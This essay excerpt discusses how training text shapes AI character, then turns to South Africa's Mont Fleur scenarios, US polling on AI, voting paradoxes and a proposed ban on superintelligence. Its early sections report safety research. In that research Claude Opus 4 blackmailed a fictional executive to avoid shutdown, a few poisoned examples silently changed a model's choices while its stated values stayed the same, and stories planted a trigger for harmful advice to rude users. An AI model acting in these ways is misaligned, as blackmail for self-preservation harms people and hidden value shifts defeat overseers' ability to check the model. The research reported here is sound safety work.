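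Minder and colleagues provide some evidence for starting earlier. They added short reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each reflection, an assistant commented on the text in the first person, based on a written list of values. Models that received these reflections from the start made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models that received them only at the end. The advantage grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one with more training. The larger model had only 3 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the trend continues in the bigger models people use.

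### Why Claude blackmailed people

The best-known case of an AI acting like a character in a story comes from Anthropic's tests. In one fictional scenario, a company plans to shut an AI down, and the AI finds emails showing that the executive responsible is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account, considers whether post-training caused such behaviour by accidentally rewarding it. Misbehaviour fell slightly when Anthropic ran a smaller version of post-training, which is evidence against that possibility. The paper concludes that post-training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when Claude had to act alone with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic situations. In a related test,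 Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits this explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that live up to it. The stories were not about blackmail, and many dealt with ordinary difficult conversations, but the model's blackmail rate still fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

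The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers publicly blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't establish this. Stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail, but that doesn't show that stories about evil AI caused it, and Anthropic doesn't report training a Claude model without them. The technical account says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

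Several differences could explain why Anthropic's documents helped and OpenAI's did not. Anthropic's described one particular character in detail and gave the reasons for its choices, while OpenAI's described many unrelated AIs. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, which could have strengthened the documents' effect, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time.

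Including reasons seems to help in conversational training too. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. Claude did equally well after training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma. Anthropic has since combined several of these methods, and says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test.

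### How easily later training undoes the lesson

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much contrary training it takes to undo the effect of such documents. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same choice. When the rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

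The researchers then changed 164 of those examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, and repeated the experiment. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a company that only asked its model about its values would have missed the change.

Stories can strongly affect a model if they come late enough in training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users.

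None of the characters was an AI. In further experiments, the assistant picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it, so a helpful character influenced it more than a sarcastic or dismissive one. A story about a courteous adviser who turns on people may therefore be riskier for an assistant than one about a murderous robot. But the researchers trained their model directly on the stories, which gave each one far more weight than it would have among the billions of documents in pretraining.

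### A drop in the ocean

Some readers of AI 2027 told the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, that describing a treacherous AI might help create one. The team replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written in 2025, before the experiments by Tice and colleagues and by OpenAI.

Its main argument is that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude behaves mostly like the assistant its developers trained it to be, and very little like the Terminator. The team also discusses an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which Claude cheated more after training on fake documents that described it as often cheating on tasks. Even simple post-training removed most of the effect. The team worries more about reinforcement learning on hard problems, which is how Agent-4 becomes misaligned in AI 2027.

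Later evidence mostly supports this ranking. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, a few examples outweighed 190 million tokens, and in OpenAI's, reinforcement learning removed most of the differences. The blackmail case is the main exception. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, pretraining still governs a model's behaviour in situations that post-training didn't cover, a possibility that a reader had raised in a comment on the team's reply. An AI powerful enough to take over would probably face many such situations, so the exception could matter a great deal.

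The team also argues that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean". The numbers support this for a single scenario. One of 50,000 tokens would have to appear 110,000 times to match the volume of bad examples that Tice and colleagues spread through training, and those had no effect on their base model's answers to held-out questions. The argument is weaker for all dark writing taken together, because the filtering result suggests that the whole body of writing about AI does make a difference, at least in small models.

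To reduce the risk that stories about misaligned AI make AI systems worse, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies leave such stories out of the training text. This would be much easier than persuading everyone in the world to stop writing them. The team adds that if bad stories can make AI worse, good ones should make it better, so people who fear the effect should be working on good ones. It also hopes that companies will never have to rely on any of this, because it thinks that switching on a superintelligence whose values might depend on odd details of its training text would mean they had already failed.

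### What authors and companies should do

The evidence gives people little reason to stop writing dark scenarios. The risk from any single text appears tiny, and a warning can help people prevent a disaster. Tice and colleagues also drew much of their material from dark scenarios. The good examples that worked so well show an AI resisting the temptations that safety researchers had described. If nobody had written about how an AI might deceive its developers, Tice and colleagues would have had little idea what to test for or what good conduct would look like.

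Writers can take a simple precaution by not giving a treacherous AI the name of a real one. The AI Futures Project reports an expert's view that texts about a specific, named model are more worrying than texts about AI in general, because a later model might identify with the one described. AI 2027 uses invented names. The team admits that an AI might recognise itself anyway if the story came true in enough detail, but doesn't expect the story to be that accurate.

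Companies have far more influence, because they select the training text. Adding good examples to it appears to help more than filtering it. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices after post-training from 34% to 28%, while adding good examples lowered it to 9%. Heavy filtering could also deprive a model of knowledge about the dangers that people want its help with. Plan A, for example, depends on AIs that do alignment research, which they could hardly do without knowledge of how an AI might deceive people. Companies should also check the later stages of training for examples that reward the wrong motive, and test a model's behavior as well as its stated values.

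Whoever selects the examples decides the AI's character. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and had its models write the stories. Tice and colleagues point out that people with bad intentions could use the same method to give an AI their values.

Ed Finn argues in his newsletter that people have told AI too many "scary bedtime stories", and he counts thousands of novels, scripts and other works (*Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, 2026). Writing more hopeful forecasts would not necessarily give AI better examples to follow, because a forecast can describe a good future without showing an AI behaving well. Amodei's essay on abundance describes cured diseases and growing economies, but it teaches a model very little about what to do when someone plans to replace the model, or when cheating would earn a better score. A story about a prosperous world might even feature an AI that deceives everyone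 for their own good.

Tice and colleagues added friendly AI characters to old novels, including a steadfast AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*, but this worked much less well than their targeted documents. They suspect that too much of the fiction was plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply lessons from everyday adventures to high-stakes decisions. Anthropic had more success with stories that described the AI's reasons and inner struggles, though it isn't sure which features of the stories mattered.

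A very dark story can also provide an example of good conduct. One of the documents OpenAI used is set in a data centre where AIs monitor one another for treachery, and its hero, an AI called Astra, chooses to be honest. People can therefore plan around a catastrophe, or around no particular future, and still give AI models good examples to learn from.

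## The Mont Fleur scenarios: a small group offers a country four futures

Experiments can measure how a story affects a reader or an AI model, but not whether stories can help a divided country choose its future. South Africans tried using stories for this purpose in 1991 and 1992. President F. W. de Klerk had legalised Nelson Mandela's party, the African National Congress (ANC), in 1990, but nobody knew whether apartheid would end peacefully or what would replace it. While the parties negotiated, 22 politicians, business people, trade unionists and academics met at the Mont Fleur conference centre outside Cape Town and wrote four short stories about the country's next ten years.

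### An exercise of the left

In 1986, before the Mont Fleur scenarios, the mining company Anglo American published two scenarios of its own, a "High Road" of negotiation and a "Low Road" of confrontation. According to Galer's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (2004), the company's team presented them to between 25,000 and 30,000 people.

Pieter le Roux and Vincent Maphai, professors at the ANC-aligned University of the Western Cape, wanted an answer from the opposition. They asked Adam Kahane, who led a scenario team at Shell, to run the meetings. Kahane recalls in *Transformative Scenario Planning* (2012) that they first called the project "An Alternative Scenario Planning Exercise of the Left". He advised le Roux to include some "awkward sods" who would challenge the others.

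Le Roux put the group together after consulting members of the ANC and the more radical Pan-Africanist Congress (PAC). Nobody elected its members, and they spoke only for themselves. *The Mont Fleur Scenarios*, Global Business Network's later reprint of the group's 1992 report, lists four ANC officials, a PAC economist and a senior manager from the Chamber of Mines among the participants. It lists no politician from the governing National Party and nobody from the Inkatha Freedom Party, a rival of the ANC. Kahane calls Inkatha's absence a weakness in his introduction to the reprint.

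### What could happen before what should

Kahane asked the group to talk only about what could happen, not what they predicted or wanted. They had been fighting for years over what should happen, some from prison or exile, and if they had discussed it again they would probably have repeated their parties' positions. Telling a story didn't commit anyone to a position, so people could tell stories that embarrassed their own side. Trevor Manuel, the ANC's head of economic policy, suggested a story like Chile's called "Growth through Repression", a play on his party's slogan, "Growth through Redistribution".

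The members could reject a story because it was implausible, but not because they disliked it. The same test of plausibility applied to stories they wanted to believe. Mosebyane Malatsi, the PAC economist, described the Chinese army helping to defeat the South African government. As soon as he had told it, he realised it couldn't happen and sat down.

The meetings also let enemies get to know each other. Howard Gabriels had been an official of the mineworkers' union during a 1987 strike in which 15 workers died, and Johann Liebenberg had negotiated for the mine owners. Gabriels later said that Mont Fleur allowed each of them to see the world from the other's point of view.

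Over three workshops between September 1991 and March 1992, the group narrowed 30 stories to nine and then to four, testing each for plausibility and internal consistency.

### Three warnings and a moderate target

The four stories come from three questions, asked in order. Will the negotiations produce a settlement? Will the transition be quick and decisive? Will the new government's policies be sustainable? The first question answered "no" determines which of the three warnings follows, and three "yes" answers lead to the Flamingos.

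| Scenario | What leaders do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | The white government hardens its position, talks fail, and it governs with "moderate" allies | Mass resistance and repression; money and skilled people leave; the parties probably return to talks in a poorer country |
| Lame Duck | The parties agree on a long compulsory coalition with minority vetoes | The coalition makes weak decisions that satisfy nobody; investors wait to see who will govern next |
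| Icarus | An elected government spends heavily to clear the backlogs it inherited, and controls prices and foreign exchange | A year or two of spectacular growth, then huge deficits, inflation, collapse and probably authoritarian rule |
| Flight of the Flamingos | A decisive settlement, then targeted social spending within the limits of the economy | Business slowly gains confidence, investment and jobs increase, and growth averages almost 5% a year |

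Each warning was aimed at people who hoped for the policy it described. Some in government and business wanted a deal with their allies instead of their opponents, which leads to Ostrich. Business also tended to prefer a long transition because it seemed safer, but in Lame Duck the long wait creates uncertainty that keeps investors away. In Icarus, the poor people the government meant to help end up worse off than before.

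The group drafted Ostrich ten days after white voters overwhelmingly backed negotiations, when most observers expected an interim government within months. By the time the report appeared, the negotiations were in trouble and the scenario no longer seemed far-fetched.

Flight of the Flamingos was a moderate target. Its name comes from the way flamingos take off slowly and fly together. In the story, richer groups' income grows by 1–3% a year and poorer groups' income by 6–9%. Over ten years, that would raise income by about 10–34% for the richer groups and about 80–140% for the poorer groups.

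The group didn't agree on what should come afterwards. Some members thought the Flamingos would prepare the way for socialism, and others expected freer markets. They could still support the same path for the next decade, much as MacAskill hopes that people with different ideals could support a viatopia. Mont Fleur shows that opponents can reach this kind of agreement, at least in a small group that has time to talk.

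### From the conference centre to the parties

The group published its stories as a newspaper insert and made a 30-minute video with cartoons. Members presented the scenarios to more than 50 organisations by one count and more than 100 by another. Their audiences included the leaders of the ANC, the PAC and the National Party. The scenarios' names spread into public speech. A preacher urged a congregation to be Flamingos, a caller to a rural radio programme worried about Lame Duck, and De Klerk defended his policies by saying, "I am not an ostrich." These anecdotes don't show how many people changed their minds.

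Icarus had the most influence on the parties. The ANC's supporters expected the party to borrow and spend to repair the damage of apartheid. Manuel and his deputy, Tito Mboweni, supported the group's presentation to the party's leaders, including Mandela. Some leaders objected, but Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party, cited the failure of socialist programmes in the Soviet Union and argued that they should take Icarus seriously.

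When Malatsi and le Roux presented the scenarios to the PAC's leaders, one of them asked why there was no story of a successful revolution. Malatsi offered to put one to the group if anybody could tell it convincingly, but le Roux recalled that nobody could. Malatsi was in effect asking the leaders for what AI 2040 calls scenario scrutiny. They then spent a full day debating strategy, and the PAC later gave up its armed struggle, joined the election and revised its economic policies.

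### Whether Icarus changed economic policy

After winning the 1994 election, the ANC surprised many observers with its strict control of public spending. In 1996 it adopted a market-friendly strategy called Growth, Employment and Redistribution (GEAR). Manuel was finance minister for 13 years, and Mboweni ran the central bank for ten. In 1999 Mboweni told bankers, "We are not Icarus." Manuel said in 2000 that government policy did not come directly from Mont Fleur, but that a fair amount of it could be traced back there.

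Kahane, who ran the meetings, makes the strongest claim for Mont Fleur in *Learning from Experience* (Kahane, 2010), where he writes that it helped to avert an economic disaster. Two years later, he called its contribution important but "not dramatic or decisive". He has built a career on running such exercises, so he isn't a neutral judge. A later history commissioned by the United Nations Development Programme called the project a spectacular success, but Galer notes that the history relied mainly on interviews with participants.

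One of Kahane's examples suggests that the contacts mattered as well as the scenarios. Mont Fleur brought Manuel together with de Klerk's finance minister, Derek Keys, who attended a later workshop and offered to share a briefing on the state of the economy. Manuel passed the briefing on to Mandela, who said it frightened him and decided to break the deadlock in the negotiations.

Historians and economists offer other explanations for the ANC's caution. In *Swimming Against the Tide*, Freund finds signs of a moderate economic policy in ANC documents from before 1990. Mboweni and other future policymakers had also met representatives of the South African finance ministry in Switzerland in 1989. In *The role and influence of the IMF on economic policy*, Padayachee and Fine (2018) attribute the change mostly to local business, the remaining power of the apartheid state and the views of some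 senior ANC economists. They reject the common belief that a 1993 loan from the International Monetary Fund forced the change, because the loan had few or no conditions.

These explanations don't rule out Mont Fleur's influence, because Manuel and Mboweni were both members of the group and senior figures in the ANC's economics department. They may have learned caution in the group, or they may already have been cautious and used Icarus to persuade their colleagues. The PAC is better evidence that the stories changed minds, since its leaders had not helped write them and held very different views, but that account also comes from members of the group. Most likely, Mont Fleur gave cautious leaders a memorable argument for a policy that other powerful people also wanted.

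### A contest "rigged from the start"

Mont Fleur's harshest critic is Patrick Bond, a political economist who worked on the Reconstruction and Development Programme, the new government's 1994 plan for meeting basic needs. In *Elite Transition*, Bond calls Mont Fleur a contest "rigged from the start" and says its real purpose was to discredit the ANC's policy of growth through redistribution. He argues that exercises like this drew political leaders and their advisers into a comfortable consensus and excluded dissenters. He agrees with Kahane that the process had influence, but thinks the influence was bad.

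Galer concedes some truth in the view that the scenario exercises served business interests. But he argues that Bond overlooks the exercises' value as conversations, which can give opponents a common language regardless of how good the economic analysis is.

Bond's criticism is strongest against the third question, whether the government's policies will be sustainable. An unsustainable policy fails by definition, so the story can't show how much spending is too much. The original report acknowledges that nobody knew how far South Africa could go before it crashed. Anybody could therefore use Icarus against almost any expensive policy. Before the 2024 election, a writer in the Mail & Guardian was still comparing worries about the cost of national health insurance to the Icarus scenario.

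The four scenarios also did not include one in which rapid redistribution works. Left-wing economists in the Macro-Economic Research Group, which Mandela had launched in 1991, were working on a more interventionist programme at the time. Freund writes that the ANC eventually rejected it at the urging of business. A set of AI scenarios that did not include a successful halt would put supporters of a halt at the same disadvantage.

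South Africa avoided Icarus, the future the scenarios warned against, but did not clearly reach the Flamingos, the one they held up as a target. According to Kahane, growth rose from 1% a year in the decade before 1994 to 3% in the decade after. That was less than the 5% in the Flamingos story, and the end of sanctions probably helped too. In the story, poorer people gain mainly by finding formal jobs, but Bond reports that the economy lost 71,000 jobs in 1996, when GEAR had predicted 126,000 new ones. Other critics say that the poorest 40% of households became worse off.

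Voters had little say in this choice. They elected the government in 1994, but when Manuel announced GEAR two years later, he called its broad outlines "non-negotiable". An unelected group can legitimately suggest futures, but it has much less authority if its members later carry out their preferred one without asking the public again.

### Why AI developers may not come to the table

The South Africans had a strong reason to talk because each side could ruin the other's plans. The government couldn't end the unrest without the ANC, and the ANC couldn't revive the economy without investors. The original report lists several groups, including trade unions and the right wing, that could each prevent the Flight of the Flamingos scenario.

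Most people affected by AI have no such veto. A company can train a more capable model without the agreement of its critics, most governments or the workers it may replace. Amodei didn't need anyone's agreement to delay Anthropic's next model, and he won't need it to resume training. The United States and China are closer to the South African case, because each fears what the other might build and neither can remove the danger alone. Their leaders have started talking, but each country can still keep developing AI without the other.

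The timetable in South Africa was also less clear than it seems in hindsight. The parties set an election date only in mid-1993, after the group had dissolved. But its members agreed that the country was in crisis and that its problems might become impossible to solve before the end of the decade. People who work on AI disagree about whether they face an emergency. The AI Futures Project thinks they do, while Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a normal technology.

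It is harder to agree on what could happen with AI. The Mont Fleur group could point to spending booms and crashes in Latin America, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. The group's warnings also described disasters that a country could survive. In Ostrich the parties eventually return to negotiations, and in Icarus the government may reverse its policy. An AI takeover might leave nobody able to negotiate or reverse a policy.

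These differences make it unlikely that a similar group could settle the future of AI, but Mont Fleur's method could improve the scenarios people write about it. Five forecasters with similar concerns wrote AI 2027, and its critics had to respond from outside. A similar exercise for AI would ask company executives, American and Chinese officials, people who fear AI could cause human extinction, and scholars of present harms to write a small set of stories together. They wouldn't have to agree on a policy, but if they could agree on which stories were plausible, the public would know which disagreements were about facts and which were about values.

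The organisers would have to choose between influential participants and representative ones. Global Business Network's reprint recommends choosing respected leaders, and Mont Fleur probably mattered because some of its members went on to run the economy. Organisers of a public deliberation could instead choose ordinary people by lot. They would represent the population better but have less power to act on what they learned.

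## Surveys and ballots: how far the public agrees

The 22 people at Mont Fleur spoke only for themselves. Learning what a whole population wants requires a survey or a ballot. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times, and large majorities want it developed more slowly and kept under human control. Pollsters have asked much less often which future people would prefer.

### Twelve futures to choose from

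The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, did ask that question, but his respondents were self-selected. His 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes twelve futures, and he invited readers to say which they preferred in an online survey. The table shortens the summary in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017).

| Future | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace under property rights |
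| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploaded minds live in peace without property, on a guaranteed income |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve |
| Protector god | An almost all-powerful AI makes people happier, but hides so well that many doubt it exists |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it produces, for good or ill |
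| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone building another |
| Descendants | AIs replace humanity, which sees them as worthy heirs |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state permanently bans some AI research |
| Reversion | Society gives up modern technology, in the style of the Amish |
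| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means before it builds superintelligence |

In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) also asked people whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. He published results as they came in, most recently for the first 14,866 respondents.

The people who ranked the twelve futures chose to take part, so their answers can't show what the public wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) mentions high engagement from the institute's own readers and counts more than 50,000 people drawn to the survey, though that figure may include visitors who never finished it. A random sample of 14,866 would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but adding more volunteers only gives a more precise measure of the kind of person who volunteers.

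The list of futures also limited the answers. People themselves prevent superintelligence and survive in only two of the listed futures, a surveillance state and an Amish-style society. Someone who wanted modern medicine, useful AI tools and a treaty against superintelligence had no matching option, just as a future that some people favoured was missing at Mont Fleur. With twelve options, a future could also come first with 9% of the vote.

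### The Future of Life Institute's poll

Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped found, commissioned a more conventional survey, which polled 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. According to *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), participants first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, which roughly correspond to AGI and superintelligence, and then answered questions about the benefits and risks.

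On expert-level AI, 17% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop it and another 40% wanted development halted until it was safe and controllable. Together these groups made up 57%, compared with 64% for superhuman AI. Only 5% wanted either technology "as quickly as possible". Slow, heavily regulated development was favoured by 73%, while 12% opposed strong regulation. About half expected expert-level AI within two years and superhuman AI within five, so many were answering about technology they expected soon.

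The institute has described the 64% in two ways. In the survey's highlights, the figure includes both people who would wait for proof of safety and people who would never allow superhuman AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release, mentions only waiting for scientific agreement. The first description is more likely to be correct, since the institute combined the answers on expert-level AI in the same way. The two groups want different futures, though both would vote for a ban today.

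The sponsor has an obvious interest in the result, since it released the poll together with its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its president, Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted full speed from 100%. That would count the 31% who gave some other answer as opponents of a race, along with the 64% who wanted to wait or never build it. The poll is more useful than the slogan, and pollsters who weren't campaigning for a ban have since found similar majorities on related questions.

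### Agreement about speed

In September 2026 AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The match with the Future of Life Institute's 64% is a coincidence, since thinking AI is developing too fast is a milder opinion than wanting to halt it. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54%.

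Different pollsters get similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, while 2% said too slowly and 16% were unsure. In the spring, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of both parties and of independents agreed, with a gap of only five points between the parties. Few Americans in any of these polls want AI to go faster.

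Opinion differs more between countries. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. Pew didn't ask about superintelligence, so South Koreans might still want to forbid it, but people in other countries may not share the American majority's view.

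### Agreement about what to avoid

People also agree on some of what they want to protect. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

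These results don't show which future people want. A truck driver from Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He might be content with AI that cured diseases without taking his job, while someone afraid of extinction might be content with automated trucks. If both said that AI is moving too fast, a pollster would count them together even though they may want different futures.

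People also disagree about which humans should control AI. Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, international scientific organisations were the most popular choice, with national government agencies a close second. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

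These results fit Popper's view that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals, but they don't prove it, because the pollsters asked a lot about dangers and very little about ideals. The data show broad American agreement on slowing AI and keeping people in charge of it, but they don't show whether Americans agree on which future to aim at.

The questions also leave out the downsides of slowing AI, and mentioning a downside can change the answers a lot. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose one. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 to a monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Pollsters could cheaply test whether support for slowing AI would also fall if the question mentioned a cancer treatment arriving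 five years later.

### Three futures and no winner

If the public were asked to choose a target, their answers might not determine one, even if everyone answered sincerely and nobody wanted extinction.

Take three invented options. In F, developers build superintelligence fast. In S, they build it slowly, much as in Plan A. In T, they build only tools. Three groups of voters, all the same size, rank them as follows:

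- F, then S, then T. They want the benefits soon and would accept a delay, but not a permanent limit.
- S, then T, then F. They want superintelligence once it is safe, and would rather go without than hurry.
- T, then F, then S. They want no superintelligence, but if it is coming anyway they would prefer it to arrive before governments have built a system for controlling everyone's computers.

| Vote | Who supports the winner | Result |
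|---|---|---|
| F against S | Voters who rank F-S-T and T-F-S | F wins with two-thirds |
| S against T | Voters who rank F-S-T and S-T-F | S wins with two-thirds |
| T against F | Voters who rank S-T-F and T-F-S | T wins with two-thirds |

F beats S, S beats T, and T beats F. Whichever of the three futures the country picks, two-thirds of voters would prefer one specific alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. If all three groups also ranked extinction last, a pollster could truthfully report that 100% of the public agreed on the worst outcome, but that agreement would not help the public choose among F, S and T.

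Whoever sets the order of the votes determines the winner. If F meets S first, F wins and then loses to T. If S meets T first, S wins and then loses to F. If T meets F first, T wins and then loses to S. An organiser who knows the rankings can therefore get the future they prefer by holding it back until the last round.

A cleverer voting system can't remove the difficulty altogether. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a consistent ranking for society can meet four modest conditions:

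- It works whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Every real system fails to meet at least one of these conditions, usually the third, which is why a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins. Arrow's theorem doesn't show that voting is useless or that cycles are common. It also concerns rankings, so it doesn't apply to a method in which people score each future from 0 to 10, but then somebody has to decide whether one person's 7 means the same as another's.

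### A compromise with few first choices

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black identified a large class of cases in which majority votes do not cycle. In these cases, the options lie along a line, such as from most to least AI, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The median voter's favourite then beats every alternative.

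With three options on a line, this means nobody ranks the middle one last. In the cycle above each option comes last for somebody, so none of them can serve as the middle. Now take 100 voters who do see F, S and T as a line:

- 40 rank them F, S, T.
- 20 put S first.
- 40 rank them T, S, F.

S beats F by 60 to 40, because the 20 people who like S best join the 40 who like T best. It also beats T by 60 to 40, because those who like F best prefer S to T. But only 20 people put S first, so a poll that asked for favourites would show a country split evenly between racing and tools, with little interest in anything in between. In an election with a run-off, S would drop out first. If 11 of its 20 supporters preferred F to T, F would then win by 51 to 49, even though 60 of the 100 voters prefer S to F.

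This is the best formal argument for a middle path on AI, but it proves only that a compromise can win a majority against each rival even when almost nobody loves it. A lack of enthusiasm for Plan A or viatopia is therefore weak evidence that people would reject either one.

But the middle option wins only if the median voter prefers it, and calling a plan moderate doesn't change that voter's preference. If 55 of the 100 voters ranked the options T-S-F, T would beat S, the middle option, by 55 to 45.

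The result is also fragile. Suppose 15 of the 40 voters who rank the options T-S-F read Naam's criticism of Plan A and conclude that slow development under government control is worse than fast development. F then beats S by 55 to 45, while S still beats T by 60 to 40. If at least 11 of the voters who put S first prefer T to F, T beats F and the cycle returns. This could easily happen with real voters, because speed is only one of the things they disagree about. Black's guarantee generally fails once people also care separately about who controls AI and who gets the money.

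A vote also can't show that S is safe. If slow development ends in extinction anyway, as MIRI's Nate Soares fears it might, the 60 voters will have chosen wrongly. The surveys above don't ask people to rank several futures or choose between them in pairs, which pollsters would have to do to learn whether the real public's preferences look more like the cycle or the compromise.

### Forty-one local votes

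People give up nothing by answering a survey, and their answers aren't binding. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters passed 27 measures restricting data centres and rejected 13 favourable to them. The 27 include five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

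The clearest result came earlier, in June, when Monterey Park, California, voted 10,321 to 1,362 (88%) to ban data centers until voters reverse the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Baustin (2026) puts the city's population at about 60,000 in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*. The votes for the ban therefore equal about 17% of the population, which includes children and others who can't vote.

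These votes decide whether a company may build a data centre in a particular place, but not how capable AI becomes, because the company can build in another county or country. Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a restriction by two to one when a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI was already under construction there. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) points out that city rules have less force than a state ban or a national moratorium. Enough local refusals could still make computing power scarcer and more expensive, which would slow AI even though nobody had voted on how fast it should develop.

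*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists the worries voters gave: water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the local grid. The 40 votes should therefore not be read as votes against superintelligence. Residents may vote against a noisy data center even if they are enthusiastic about AI, or welcome its tax revenue even if they fear AI.

The 41 communities weren't a random sample either. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a project or dispute already exists, which may partly explain why these voters were more hostile than the people in the Politico poll. Opposition does extend beyond these communities in Ohio, where 21 of the measures were held. Trapnell cites a university poll in which 71% of the state's residents favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

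Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to connect the local issue to the national one. A bill he introduced in March 2026 would stop all construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026).

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to do the following:

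- Forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place.
- Have the agency monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command.
- Punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies.
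- Commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements, allies and export controls.

The summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It separately covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matches human performance is AGI, not superintelligence. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence". Voters who support the ban as announced may therefore not support the broader ban in the summary.

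In a Future of Life Institute poll, 57% wanted expert-level AI halted, most of them only until it was safe, and 17% wanted it never developed. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, and under the broader definition their ban would also cover much of the expert-level AI the poll asked about. The poll suggests that a ban that could be lifted once AI was proven safe would be closer to what the public wants.

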